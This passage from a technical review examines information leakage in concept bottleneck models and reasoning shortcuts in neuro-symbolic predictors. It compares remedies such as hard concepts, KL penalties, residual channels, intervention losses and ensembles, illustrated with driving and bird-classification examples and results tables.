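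The votes can still reveal an input's position when the input is close to the decision boundary. An input near the boundary changes sides more often than one slightly further away, so the share of 1s is again a graded score. The clusters in the leakage test were probably far enough from the boundary that the votes were nearly unanimous.

In 2022, Marconato and colleagues proposed GlanceNets, a model that addresses unfamiliar inputs. It compresses an image into two sets of variables: named concepts, which the head uses, and unnamed factors, which serve only to reconstruct the image. It also stores a prototype, or typical concept vector, for each class.

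At test time, the model makes no prediction if an image's concepts lie far from every prototype or if it reconstructs the image badly. In one illustration, a model trained only on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 for the first reason and an 8 for the second. This blocks the kind of leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found with digits missing from the training data.

For familiar images, a GlanceNet relies on concept labels and training to keep the concepts separate from everything else. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) lists the need for a moderate number of labels as a downside. It also says that an interpretable model's concepts have to match the user's, which may differ from the factors that generated the data.

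### Penalising everything except the concept

Rounding changes the score after the network has computed it. Almudévar and colleagues instead change what the network learns. The ordinary concept loss trains a representation to contain the concept, and they add a penalty for any other information it contains.

For each concept cⱼ, the encoder turns the image x into a number zⱼ with some random noise. A second, very simple predictor guesses zⱼ from the true value of the concept alone. The penalty measures how far apart the two distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

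loss = label loss + β · concept loss + γ · Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

If the penalty reaches zero, someone who knows whether the concept is present learns nothing more about the image from zⱼ. Larger values of γ enforce this more strictly.

For yes-or-no concepts, the second predictor always guesses +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the KL term reduces to a squared distance from that target. Every image with an obstacle should therefore get an "obstacle" value of +3, whether or not the obstacle is at a junction. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so during training it also hides information encoded in very small differences between values. The fixed targets also simplify interventions, since a person can mark a concept as present by setting its value to +3.

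To test the method, the researchers left some properties of the images off the concept list. They measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary CBM | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | Label accuracy, strongest penalty |
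|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the strongest penalty removed all the hidden information that Almudévar and colleagues measured, and accuracy collapsed. They do not count this as a failure, because the named concepts carry little information about the label in these tasks. Two kinds of hard model did about equally badly, at 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so the ordinary CBM's near-perfect accuracy must have come from leakage.

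The penalty worked much less well on photographs. It hardly changed the hidden information on CIFAR-10 and left more than half of it on CUB. The researchers acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied data, and suggest that success depends on the capacity of the underlying network. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point on the three photographic datasets.

A weak penalty can also look more effective than it is. On Shapes3D, the lowest γ cut the hidden information to 2.5%, but the model still predicted every label correctly. The concepts support only about 30% accuracy, so the representation must still have encoded the label. The measure did not detect this because it covered only two omitted properties, the colours of the floor and the wall.

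Ordinary CBMs also retained properties irrelevant to the task, such as the viewing angle in Shapes3D. Even the weakest penalty removed these completely, because keeping them does not improve task performance.

Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of an ordinary CBM. Models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to interventions, especially when people corrected only some of the concepts. The method therefore requires choosing γ, and the value that works best for corrections is not the one that removes the most information.

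### Restricting the layers around the concepts

Sun and colleagues replace the trained head with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. A class's score is the sum of its concepts' probabilities. They use GPT-4 to list and describe the visible parts of each class, which produces concepts such as "pointed beak".

This makes the fur-and-tail code useless, because if cats and dogs have the same two concepts, their sums are equal whatever the individual scores are. But the label loss still trains the concept scores, and the method labels a training image only with concepts listed for its class. The model can therefore improve its "pointed beak" score by recognising the class instead of the beak, much as it can with species-level labels on CUB.

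Tapli and colleagues address a fault in many newer CBMs built on pretrained networks. These models compute concept scores as weighted sums of image features, W_c f(x), and class scores as weighted sums of the concept scores, W_f W_c f(x). The two sets of weights multiply into one, so with enough concepts the model can classify images as if the concept layer were not there. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, such models exceeded 85% accuracy when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

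Their remedy is to compute the concept scores with two layers and a non-linear step between them, so the weights no longer collapse into one set. They say this forces predictions to go through the concepts. The change prevents the algebraic shortcut but does not limit what the scores contain. Mahinpei and colleagues' concept predictor was already non-linear, and its hundred random concepts still predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy.

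### Tying concepts to parts of the image

Other methods try to make each score depend on the right part of the image. Some compare image patches with learned examples of a concept, and others first divide the image into parts. The small patches that Saralajew and colleagues used in their CUB audit guarantee that each score depends on only a small area, but a patch showing the bird's head can still be used to score its wings or tail.

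In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a person see what a concept score responds to. They train an image generator on medical images and predict the concepts from the generator's internal code. To check a concept, they gradually change the code to raise or lower the concept's score, and generate a new image at each step. The regions that consistently change show where the model locates the concept. If strengthening a skin-lesion concept altered the surrounding skin instead of the lesion, a doctor could see the problem.

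The method does not need people to mark regions in the training images. Its average F1 score for concepts was 63% on skin lesions, level with the best competing method, and 39% on chest X-rays, the same as an ordinary CBM. The researchers showed example images as evidence that it finds the right regions, but they did not measure how often it does so, and they did not measure leakage. A picture of the region also can't show whether the concept's score contains extra information about the label.

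In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) add a training term that sorts the network's internal filters, the units that respond to visual patterns, into groups, so that filters within a group respond alike and differ from those in other groups. They then score how well each group serves a single concept and how much each concept's filters stay together.

On CUB, this combined score rose from 0.500 to 0.617 and species accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.7%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. The gains were smaller on two other datasets, and all the figures come from one training run. The researchers say that well-organised filters alone do not show that a concept is based on the intended visual evidence.

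### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it blocks | What still gets through | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts with independent training | Codes in small differences between scores | Informative errors, and class identity spread over a long list | Lower accuracy, especially with an incomplete list |
| Autoregressive hard concepts | The same codes, and impossible combinations of concepts | The same, plus the effect of probabilities when the model averages samples | About 5 to 7 times the training time of a soft CBM |
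| Side channel with hard concepts | The need to hide missing information in named concepts | The missing information, through unnamed variables | About 6 to 19 times the training time, and partly unexplained predictions |
| Monte Carlo dropout with rounding | Distance from the boundary in clear cases | Position near the boundary | Many passes through the network for each prediction |
| GlanceNets | Leakage from unfamiliar inputs | Extra information in familiar inputs if the concepts are poorly separated | Refused predictions, and an added image decoder |
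| Fixed table of concepts and classes | Codes that separate classes with the same concepts | Scores that recognise the class instead of the concept | A new concept list for each set of classes |
| Penalty on extra information | Variation in a score that the concept does not explain | Nearly all the hidden information on CIFAR-10 and over half on CUB | 2 to 4 points of accuracy on photographs, and 70 or more where the label depended on leakage |
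| Non-linear concept layer | The collapse of two linear layers into one | Any information the scores contain | A slightly larger network |
| Scores from small patches | Context from the rest of the image | Cues from the wrong part of the object | 29 points of species accuracy on CUB |
| Generated images for checking concepts | Nothing directly, but it can expose a wrong region | Extra information from the right region | Training an image generator |
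| Grouped filters | Some mixing of features between concepts | Evidence from the wrong source | No clear loss of accuracy in a single run |

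## Is leakage always a fault?

When a concept list is incomplete, removing leakage also removes information the model needs for its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. On this view, concept lists are normally incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will depend on. Automatically generated lists must be incomplete too, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

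Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured the effect of an incomplete concept list. They trained several models on photographs of birds (CUB) and animals (AwA2), first with the full list and then with a random part of it. The table gives label accuracy.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
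|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, joint | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

A hybrid CBM has a side channel of unnamed values, called the residual. Both the hybrid CBM and the CEM can carry information that the concept list lacks. They lost little or no accuracy, while the ordinary CBM lost 11 to 15 points.

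### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. R stands for all the residuals together, Ĉ stands for the model's representations, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
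- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts. In the driving example with "obstacle" as the only concept, this information is the missing 0.5 bits about braking.

Localization means that a concept's own information about the label is in the part that an intervention changes. If the residual held a second copy of "obstacle", the head could keep using that copy after a person corrected the score.

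The localization formula only roughly matches this idea. Suppose the driving model separates its information perfectly, with only the obstacle in the score and only the red light in the residual. The obstacle carries 0.5 bits about braking once the light is known, but only 0.31 bits on its own, so the two sides of the formula differ even though all the information is in the right place.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that sets every concept to its true value before the head computes the label:

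L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts set to c), y)

The lowest value this loss can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the residual are known. That equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower this minimum only by putting more of the label information missing from the concepts into the residual, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that an intervention changes only the named part and that the head is flexible enough to use what it receives.

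The proof does not guarantee localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. Under L_int, the head already receives the true concept values, and using them is simpler than learning to encode the same information again elsewhere.

One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when computing L_int. After training, the neurons' own outputs predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although no loss had directly compared those outputs with the concepts.

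### The bird experiment

The main test used CUB with 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained CBM, which should leak very little, with a hybrid CBM that had 500 unnamed values and was trained with L_int. The hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent one. Their concept AUCs were almost equal, at 0.937 and 0.939, and the hybrid model also responded better to interventions.

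Espinosa Zarlenga tested whether the hybrid model still bases its predictions on the concepts. The test compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the linear heads of the hybrid and independent models. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid CBM trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

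So L_int seems to make the head weigh the named concepts much as a model without a residual would. But the comparison ignores everything outside the top five. The two models predict concepts equally well, so most of the 26-point difference in accuracy must come from the 500 unnamed values. These values can have a large effect even if their weights are small, because there are many of them and they aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

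The nearly equal AUCs are also weak evidence, because a model can match CUB's species-level labels by recognising the species. Saralajew and colleagues say that to judge whether leakage on CUB is benign, one must know where the extra information comes from and whether the scores stay grounded.

Results on other data show that the recipe needs some care. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, L_int made even a joint CBM without a residual more accurate than an independent one, but the joint model's accuracy fell when interventions began. The leaked information was in the scores, so correcting a score erased it. On SUN, a set of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions with 75% of the residual randomly switched off, to keep it from memorising the images.

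### The case against

Parisini and colleagues start from a different idea of what a CBM is for. They call a model interpretable if its output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to the levels of meaningful concepts.

Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept describes. If the model encodes signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

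If even a complex head can't predict the label from the true concepts, and no more concept labels are available, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga rejects this option because it would rule out most real tasks.

Parisini and colleagues also examined CEMs. The concept loss applies only to each concept's probability, so the vector that the head receives can also carry any other information that helps predict the label. Across the CEMs they trained, label accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors held about the label, but did not rise with concept accuracy.

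The vectors also held information about other concepts. Stronger concept supervision, which reduces this interconcept leakage in an ordinary CBM, reduced it in the CEMs' probabilities but increased it in their vectors. Checking only the probabilities would therefore give the wrong impression. The researchers found no training setting that both improved concept learning and reduced interconcept leakage in the vectors.

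### When a good response to correction is misleading

CEMs often respond well to interventions. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment leakage, which would make it weaker evidence in favour of CEMs than it seems.

A CEM has a "present" vector and an "absent" vector for each concept, and the aligned vector is the one that matches the concept's true value. During training, CEMs usually set some randomly chosen concept scores to their true values, so the head receives the aligned vector alone for those concepts. The model can therefore lower its loss by putting more information about the label into aligned vectors than into unaligned ones.

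Suppose a bird has a striped chest, but the model gives "striped chest" a score of 0.3. The concept's "present" vector contains a clear code for the species, and its "absent" vector contains a vague one. If a person sets the score to 1, the head gets the clear code and the prediction improves. This could happen even if stripes were no help in identifying the species, so the change can seem to correct the model's reasoning when it only gives the head a clearer code for the answer.

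To measure the effect, Parisini and colleagues compared how much information aligned and unaligned vectors hold about the label. They found alignment leakage on CUB and on the three-number task, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesions. It was strongest with heavy concept supervision and frequent interventions during training. They say only that such mechanisms may help explain why CEMs respond well, and the three negative results suggest that other factors also contribute.

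This objection mostly does not apply to Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment. A hybrid CBM has no pairs of vectors to choose from, and an intervention replaces one number with 0 or 1 and leaves the residual unchanged.

But leaving the residual alone causes a different problem. Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can do harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

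The same construction applies to driving. Suppose a car should brake with a force of 1 for a red light plus 3 for an obstacle, and only "red light" is on the concept list. The residual is 1 if the model predicts a red light or there is an obstacle, but not both. The head can then detect an obstacle by checking whether the red-light score and the residual differ.

Now the car approaches an obstacle with no red light, and the model wrongly predicts one.

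| | "Red light" | Residual | Obstacle, according to the head | Braking force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1 | 0 | yes | 4 |
| After correction | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0 | – | yes | 3 |

The person's correction was right, and it stopped the car from braking for the obstacle. If the model misjudges the light 1% of the time, and lights and obstacles are each present half the time, sufficiency is off by only 0.08 bits out of 1.

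L_int should discourage this code, since a residual that encoded the obstacle directly would cause no errors after correction. But L_int only covers the case where a person corrects every concept. To test partial correction, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 lowered the average label loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

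They then added a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This cut the share to 51.4%, while label accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% figure shows that harmful steps are common, but the increases in loss were small. With L_int alone, the loss rose by an average of 0.0054 at the worst point on the way, whereas correcting every concept in a model trained without L_int raised it by 0.0198.

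Another approach updates the residual when a person corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, call an unconstrained residual an "inscrutable, leak-prone prediction pathway" that interventions often leave unchanged. Their model learns how the concepts and the residual values vary together. After a correction, it shifts each residual value by the amount this relationship predicts. They report higher accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, and interventions remain effective. But the residual values still have no names, so a person can't check whether the shift was right.

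### Images unlike the training data

Leakage that is harmless on familiar images can become harmful on unfamiliar ones, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They added random black and white specks to test images, then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as an expert might when correcting a model on a noisy but still readable X-ray.

When a person corrected every concept, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its head received only the corrected scores. A CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images even after every correction, because its vectors were still computed from the noisy image.

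Under one proposed bound, any concept model should, after a correction, be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier given only the corrected concepts. Most models that allow leakage fell below this bound on noisy images.

MixCEM gives each concept a fixed vector and adds a residual vector computed from the image. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.95 the residual keeps 71% of its strength, and at p = 0.5 it disappears. This is meant to limit leakage on unfamiliar images, where concept predictions should be less certain.

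MixCEM met the bound in most tests. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, its accuracy under intervention on noisy images was up to about 48% better than the CEM's. Without intervention, however, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy on birds with 22 concepts from about 74% for both models to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. The safeguard also depends on the model being uncertain, so leakage would presumably persist when the model is confidently wrong about an unusual image.

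In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts such safety concerns as legitimate but sets them aside, mainly because all kinds of neural networks learn shortcuts. That argument is weaker for leakage poisoning, because an ordinary CBM does not have this problem once a person has corrected all its concepts.

### What happens with human users

Both sides make assumptions about users. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, while Parisini and colleagues assume that people need to supervise a model through its concepts. The two user studies by Bogani and colleagues are relevant to both assumptions, though neither was designed to test leakage.

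In the bird study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. They got 73% right on their own, 79% with the model's label, 82% with the label and concepts, and 83% when they could also change the concepts. Only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than in the label-only group, although people who chose to use the controls may have been more motivated. In the email study, excluding the people who never changed a concept made no difference.

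In the bird study, people mostly changed concepts that the model had got wrong. They changed 33% of those and 5% of the concepts it had got right. Each person made about 10 changes over 10 photographs, or roughly one of the six concepts per photograph. Verghese and colleagues' partial corrections are therefore the realistic case, and L_int's full correction is rare.

The models in these studies had only six concepts, no residual, and a separately trained head, so there was little opportunity for harmful leakage. The results show that people can benefit from concepts in a model this simple. It is an open question whether they would still benefit if 500 unnamed values also influenced the answer.

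### Which standard does a formal rule need?

Espinosa Zarlenga judges a model by its accuracy, the quality of its concepts, and its response to correction, and says that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested until someone defines what to measure. Parisini and colleagues define interpretability as whether the output can be traced to the named concepts.

A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. The independent bird model's 22 scores completely determine its answer, but they can't explain the correct one, and the model is wrong more than half the time. The hybrid model is right far more often, but its answer also depends on 500 unnamed values.

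The hybrid model is clearly the better choice for classifying birds. A formal rule such as "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes" needs traceability because it has to hold in every case, whereas accuracy and response to correction are averages over test data.

Suppose a head brakes whenever 4 · obstacle + r is greater than 2, where "obstacle" is 0 or 1 and r is a residual. If r stays above −2 on every test image, the car always brakes in testing when "obstacle" is 1, and correcting that variable works perfectly. But the head does not follow this rule for every value of r. An unfamiliar image could produce r = −3, in which case the sum would be only 1 and the car would not brake.

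A designer can still prove some rules about a model with a residual. If the designer builds the model so that r never falls below −1, the sum is at least 3 whenever "obstacle" is 1, and the rule holds whatever r encodes. The residual can still make the car brake for red lights, which the concept list leaves out. But the stricter rule that the car brakes if and only if there is an obstacle or a red light can't be proved this way, because no named variable stands for the red light.

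CEMs are harder to handle in a proof. Setting "obstacle" to 1 selects a vector that the network computes from the image, so the head receives a different input for each image. The proof would have to cover every vector the network could produce.

When leakage occurs inside an ordinary CBM's scores, the head still receives only the named scores, so a computer can check a rule for every combination of values between 0 and 1. If the "obstacle" score also encoded busy junctions, the resulting proof would still be valid for the head, but it would be about a score that means something other than "obstacle".

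## Can a concept mean the wrong thing when nothing leaks?

Suppose a driving model has two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and the car must stop if either is present. The model outputs only 0 or 1 for each concept, so small differences between scores can't carry extra information. But the model has swapped the concepts, so "pedestrian" is 1 when there is a red light and "red light" is 1 when there is a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should, because the swap doesn't change whether at least one concept is 1.

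This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gets the labels right using concepts that stand for the wrong things. Unlike a leaking score, which contains information beyond the concept it is named for, the swapped "pedestrian" score contains the right amount of information but about the wrong thing.

The table compares three models for the case where pedestrians and red lights are independent and each is present half the time. CTL is concepts-task leakage, as Parisini and colleagues define it.

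| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | CTL, "pedestrian" | CTL, "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts, but the soft "pedestrian" score also encodes red lights | 100% | 100% | 0.62 | 0 |
| The two concepts swapped | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrians reported as red lights | 100% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.62 |

The swapped model has no CTL because a red light is exactly as informative about stopping as a pedestrian is, and its interconcept leakage is also zero. The swap could still count as leakage in the broadest sense, since the "pedestrian" score contains information that the true value of "pedestrian" does not, but no commonly used leakage score would detect it.

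The last row shows that the two failures can overlap, because "red light" in that model is 1 whenever the car should stop.

Concept accuracy exposes both shortcuts, but measuring it requires concept labels. Researchers have mostly studied shortcuts in models that train without any.

### A network for the concepts and fixed rules for the label

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network computes the concepts from the image, and hand-written logical rules derive the label from the concepts. This resembles a CBM with fixed rules in place of a trained head. Training normally uses only images and correct labels, in the hope that the rules will force the concepts to take on their intended meanings.

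Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to reasoning shortcuts first released in October 2025, describe four common types:

- DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to a label. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, the probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.
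- Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, so that training can adjust how well the concepts satisfy the rules.
- The semantic loss is a training penalty for concepts that contradict the correct label under the rules. A separate network then predicts the label.
- Abductive learning works backwards from the correct label. It finds the nearest concept values that would produce this label and trains the network to output them.

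The four can give different answers only when the network is unsure about a concept. If a shortcut assigns every concept a definite value, the rules produce the same label in all four, so the shortcut works in each of them.

DeepProbLog also guarantees that its labels never contradict its concepts under the rules. The swapped model meets this guarantee. In the terms of *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), it satisfies every rule under an unintended interpretation.

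### Counting the wrong meanings

Two yes-or-no concepts allow four situations. A model that always gives the same report for the same situation amounts to a map from the four true situations to four possible reports, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" leaves these choices:

| True situation | Correct label | Reports that give this label | Choices |
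|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | 1 |
| Red light only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Both | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |

That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that get every label right. One of them gives the true concept values, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for the number of maps that preserve every label. If n_y combinations of concepts lead to label y, this number is the product of n_y^(n_y) over all labels. The formula assumes that each image determines its true concepts, that the concepts determine the label, that training covers every combination, and that the network can learn any map.

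More images of the same kinds don't remove the shortcut, because the table already covers every possible situation. Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as any model can but doesn't match the true concepts, so better optimisation can't remove it either.

The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the rule. If the label were 2 × pedestrian + red light, each situation would have its own label, from 0 to 3, and only the correct map would fit. The "or" rule gives three of the four situations the same label, and swapping the two names doesn't change the rule. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) discusses using such symmetries to group shortcuts, so that training or evaluation can treat those that differ only by a relabelling as one failure.

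### Changing the rule

A shortcut does no harm to the labels as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger by reusing the car's concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. Suppose the ambulance must then stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. A map now has to satisfy both rules:

| True situation | Normal label | Emergency label | Reports that satisfy both rules | Choices |
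|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | neither | 1 |
| Red light only | stop | go | red light | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | pedestrian, or both | 2 |
| Both | stop | stop | pedestrian, or both | 2 |

Only 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 maps survive, and the other 23 fail. With 15 of those, including the swap, the model reports only a red light in at least one situation where a pedestrian is in the road, so the ambulance drives on. With the other eight, the ambulance always stops for pedestrians but also stops needlessly at a red light.

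The three remaining shortcuts can be wrong only about the red light, and only when a pedestrian is also present. That error does not change the label under either rule, but it might under a third rule.

### What creates shortcuts and what removes them

Marconato and colleagues identify four conditions that determine how many shortcuts a task has: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the maps the network can learn. For instance, if no training image showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the model could output anything in that situation, and 36 maps would fit instead of 27.

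Each remedy changes one of these conditions. Applied to the original driving rule, the main ones leave the following numbers of maps:

| Remedy | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three stopping situations | 9 |
| Reconstruction: the concepts must contain enough information to rebuild the image | 6 |
| Training on the emergency rule as well | 4 |
| Concept labels for pedestrians in every situation | 4 |
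| Disentanglement: the network computes each concept only from its own object | 1 |
| Concept labels for everything | 1 |

Reconstruction rules out maps that give two situations the same report, but it does not rule out the swap. The emergency rule rules out as many maps as labelling every pedestrian does, because the emergency label is the same as the pedestrian label.

The researchers first tested tasks in which the training data covered every combination, including computing whether the sum of three bits is odd and adding two handwritten digits. They kept only models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Every model for the bits had learned a shortcut, and so had 83% to 100% of the models for addition, depending on the type of predictor. No model learned a shortcut when the network processed each bit or digit separately.

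Separate processing was not enough in another addition task, where the training set included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, such as 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A model can get these four sums right by reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7. The table gives concept F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages. The entropy penalty favors models that use all the concept values about equally often.

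| Remedies added to separate processing | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| The same labels and the entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both of these and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without remedies, the label F1 was still between 85% and 99%.

In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough to rule out every shortcut. Once the model reads 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 fixes the value of 6, which in turn fixes 0, and so on. But these labels alone hardly helped two of the three predictors in practice, so ruling out every shortcut in theory does not guarantee that training will find the one correct solution.

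Training models on a second task worked better. On three pairs of digits, models that learned only addition had a concept F1 of about 0%, while models that learned addition and multiplication together reached at least 98%.

### Shortcuts on real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, the driving dataset with four actions and 21 concepts. In their version of the rules, seven combinations of the relevant concepts allow the car to move forward and 280 require it to stop. For these two actions alone, 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps (a number with 692 digits) preserve every label.

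| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepProbLog with the entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Concept predictor trained on concept labels, with rules added afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| Sawada and Nakamura's CBM | 70.8% | 62.1% |

Someone choosing a version of DeepProbLog by its action score would pick the one with the entropy penalty, even though the version trained with concept labels has a concept F1 more than 12 points higher. Without concept labels, the model reported the same combination of concepts for all scenes that shared certain action labels.

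Shortcuts explain only some of the concept errors. A concept predictor trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3%, so about 21 points of DeepProbLog's shortfall seem to come from training on actions alone. Poor labels are one cause of the rest. In many scenes where the car could turn left, annotators had marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent. All versions of DeepProbLog, including those trained with concept labels, learned to predict them as absent too.

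The CBM did well on both measures, but its head also receives unnamed concepts, and nothing forces its actions to follow the traffic rules.

### Detecting shortcuts

Because the number of shortcuts depends on the task, a designer can estimate it before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of customisable tasks with measures of concept quality. The rsbench tool countrss translates the conditions on a map into a logical formula, then estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

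*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead checks whether any shortcut exists. It proves that this problem is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task. Finding the smallest change that would remove all shortcuts is NP-hard. The paper also shows that testing only exchanges of two concept values can miss a shortcut, because a longer cycle of exchanges might preserve the labels even when no single exchange does.

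rsbench includes a measure for trained models called concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that the model never reports. The model that reports pedestrians as red lights uses only two of the four combinations, "neither" and "red light", so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped model uses all four and has a collapse of zero, the same as a correct model. Like concept accuracy, the measure requires concept labels.

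Without concept labels, one can look for shortcuts by training several models and comparing their concepts. If the models all fit the task labels but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts don't rule out a shortcut, because the models may all have learned the same one, as with the exchange of parts between bird models.

A method called bears uses this comparison to warn users when concepts may be unreliable. It trains an ensemble of concept predictors to fit the labels in different ways and averages their outputs. If one predicts a pedestrian where another predicts a red light, the average gives each concept a probability of 0.5, so the user knows not to trust either. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten predictors are enough in practice.

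The ensemble has to keep track of which reports belong together. If it treated the two concepts as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, "neither" would have a probability of 0.25, and the car would keep driving a quarter of the time.

### The state of the remedies

Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies in their introduction, with the types of task on which researchers have tested them. Four have results on the BDD-OIA dataset: concept labels, the entropy penalty, abductive weak supervision, and prototypes, which tie each concept to a few labelled examples. None of the four prevents all shortcuts there. The other six, including disentanglement and training on several tasks, have no results on BDD-OIA.

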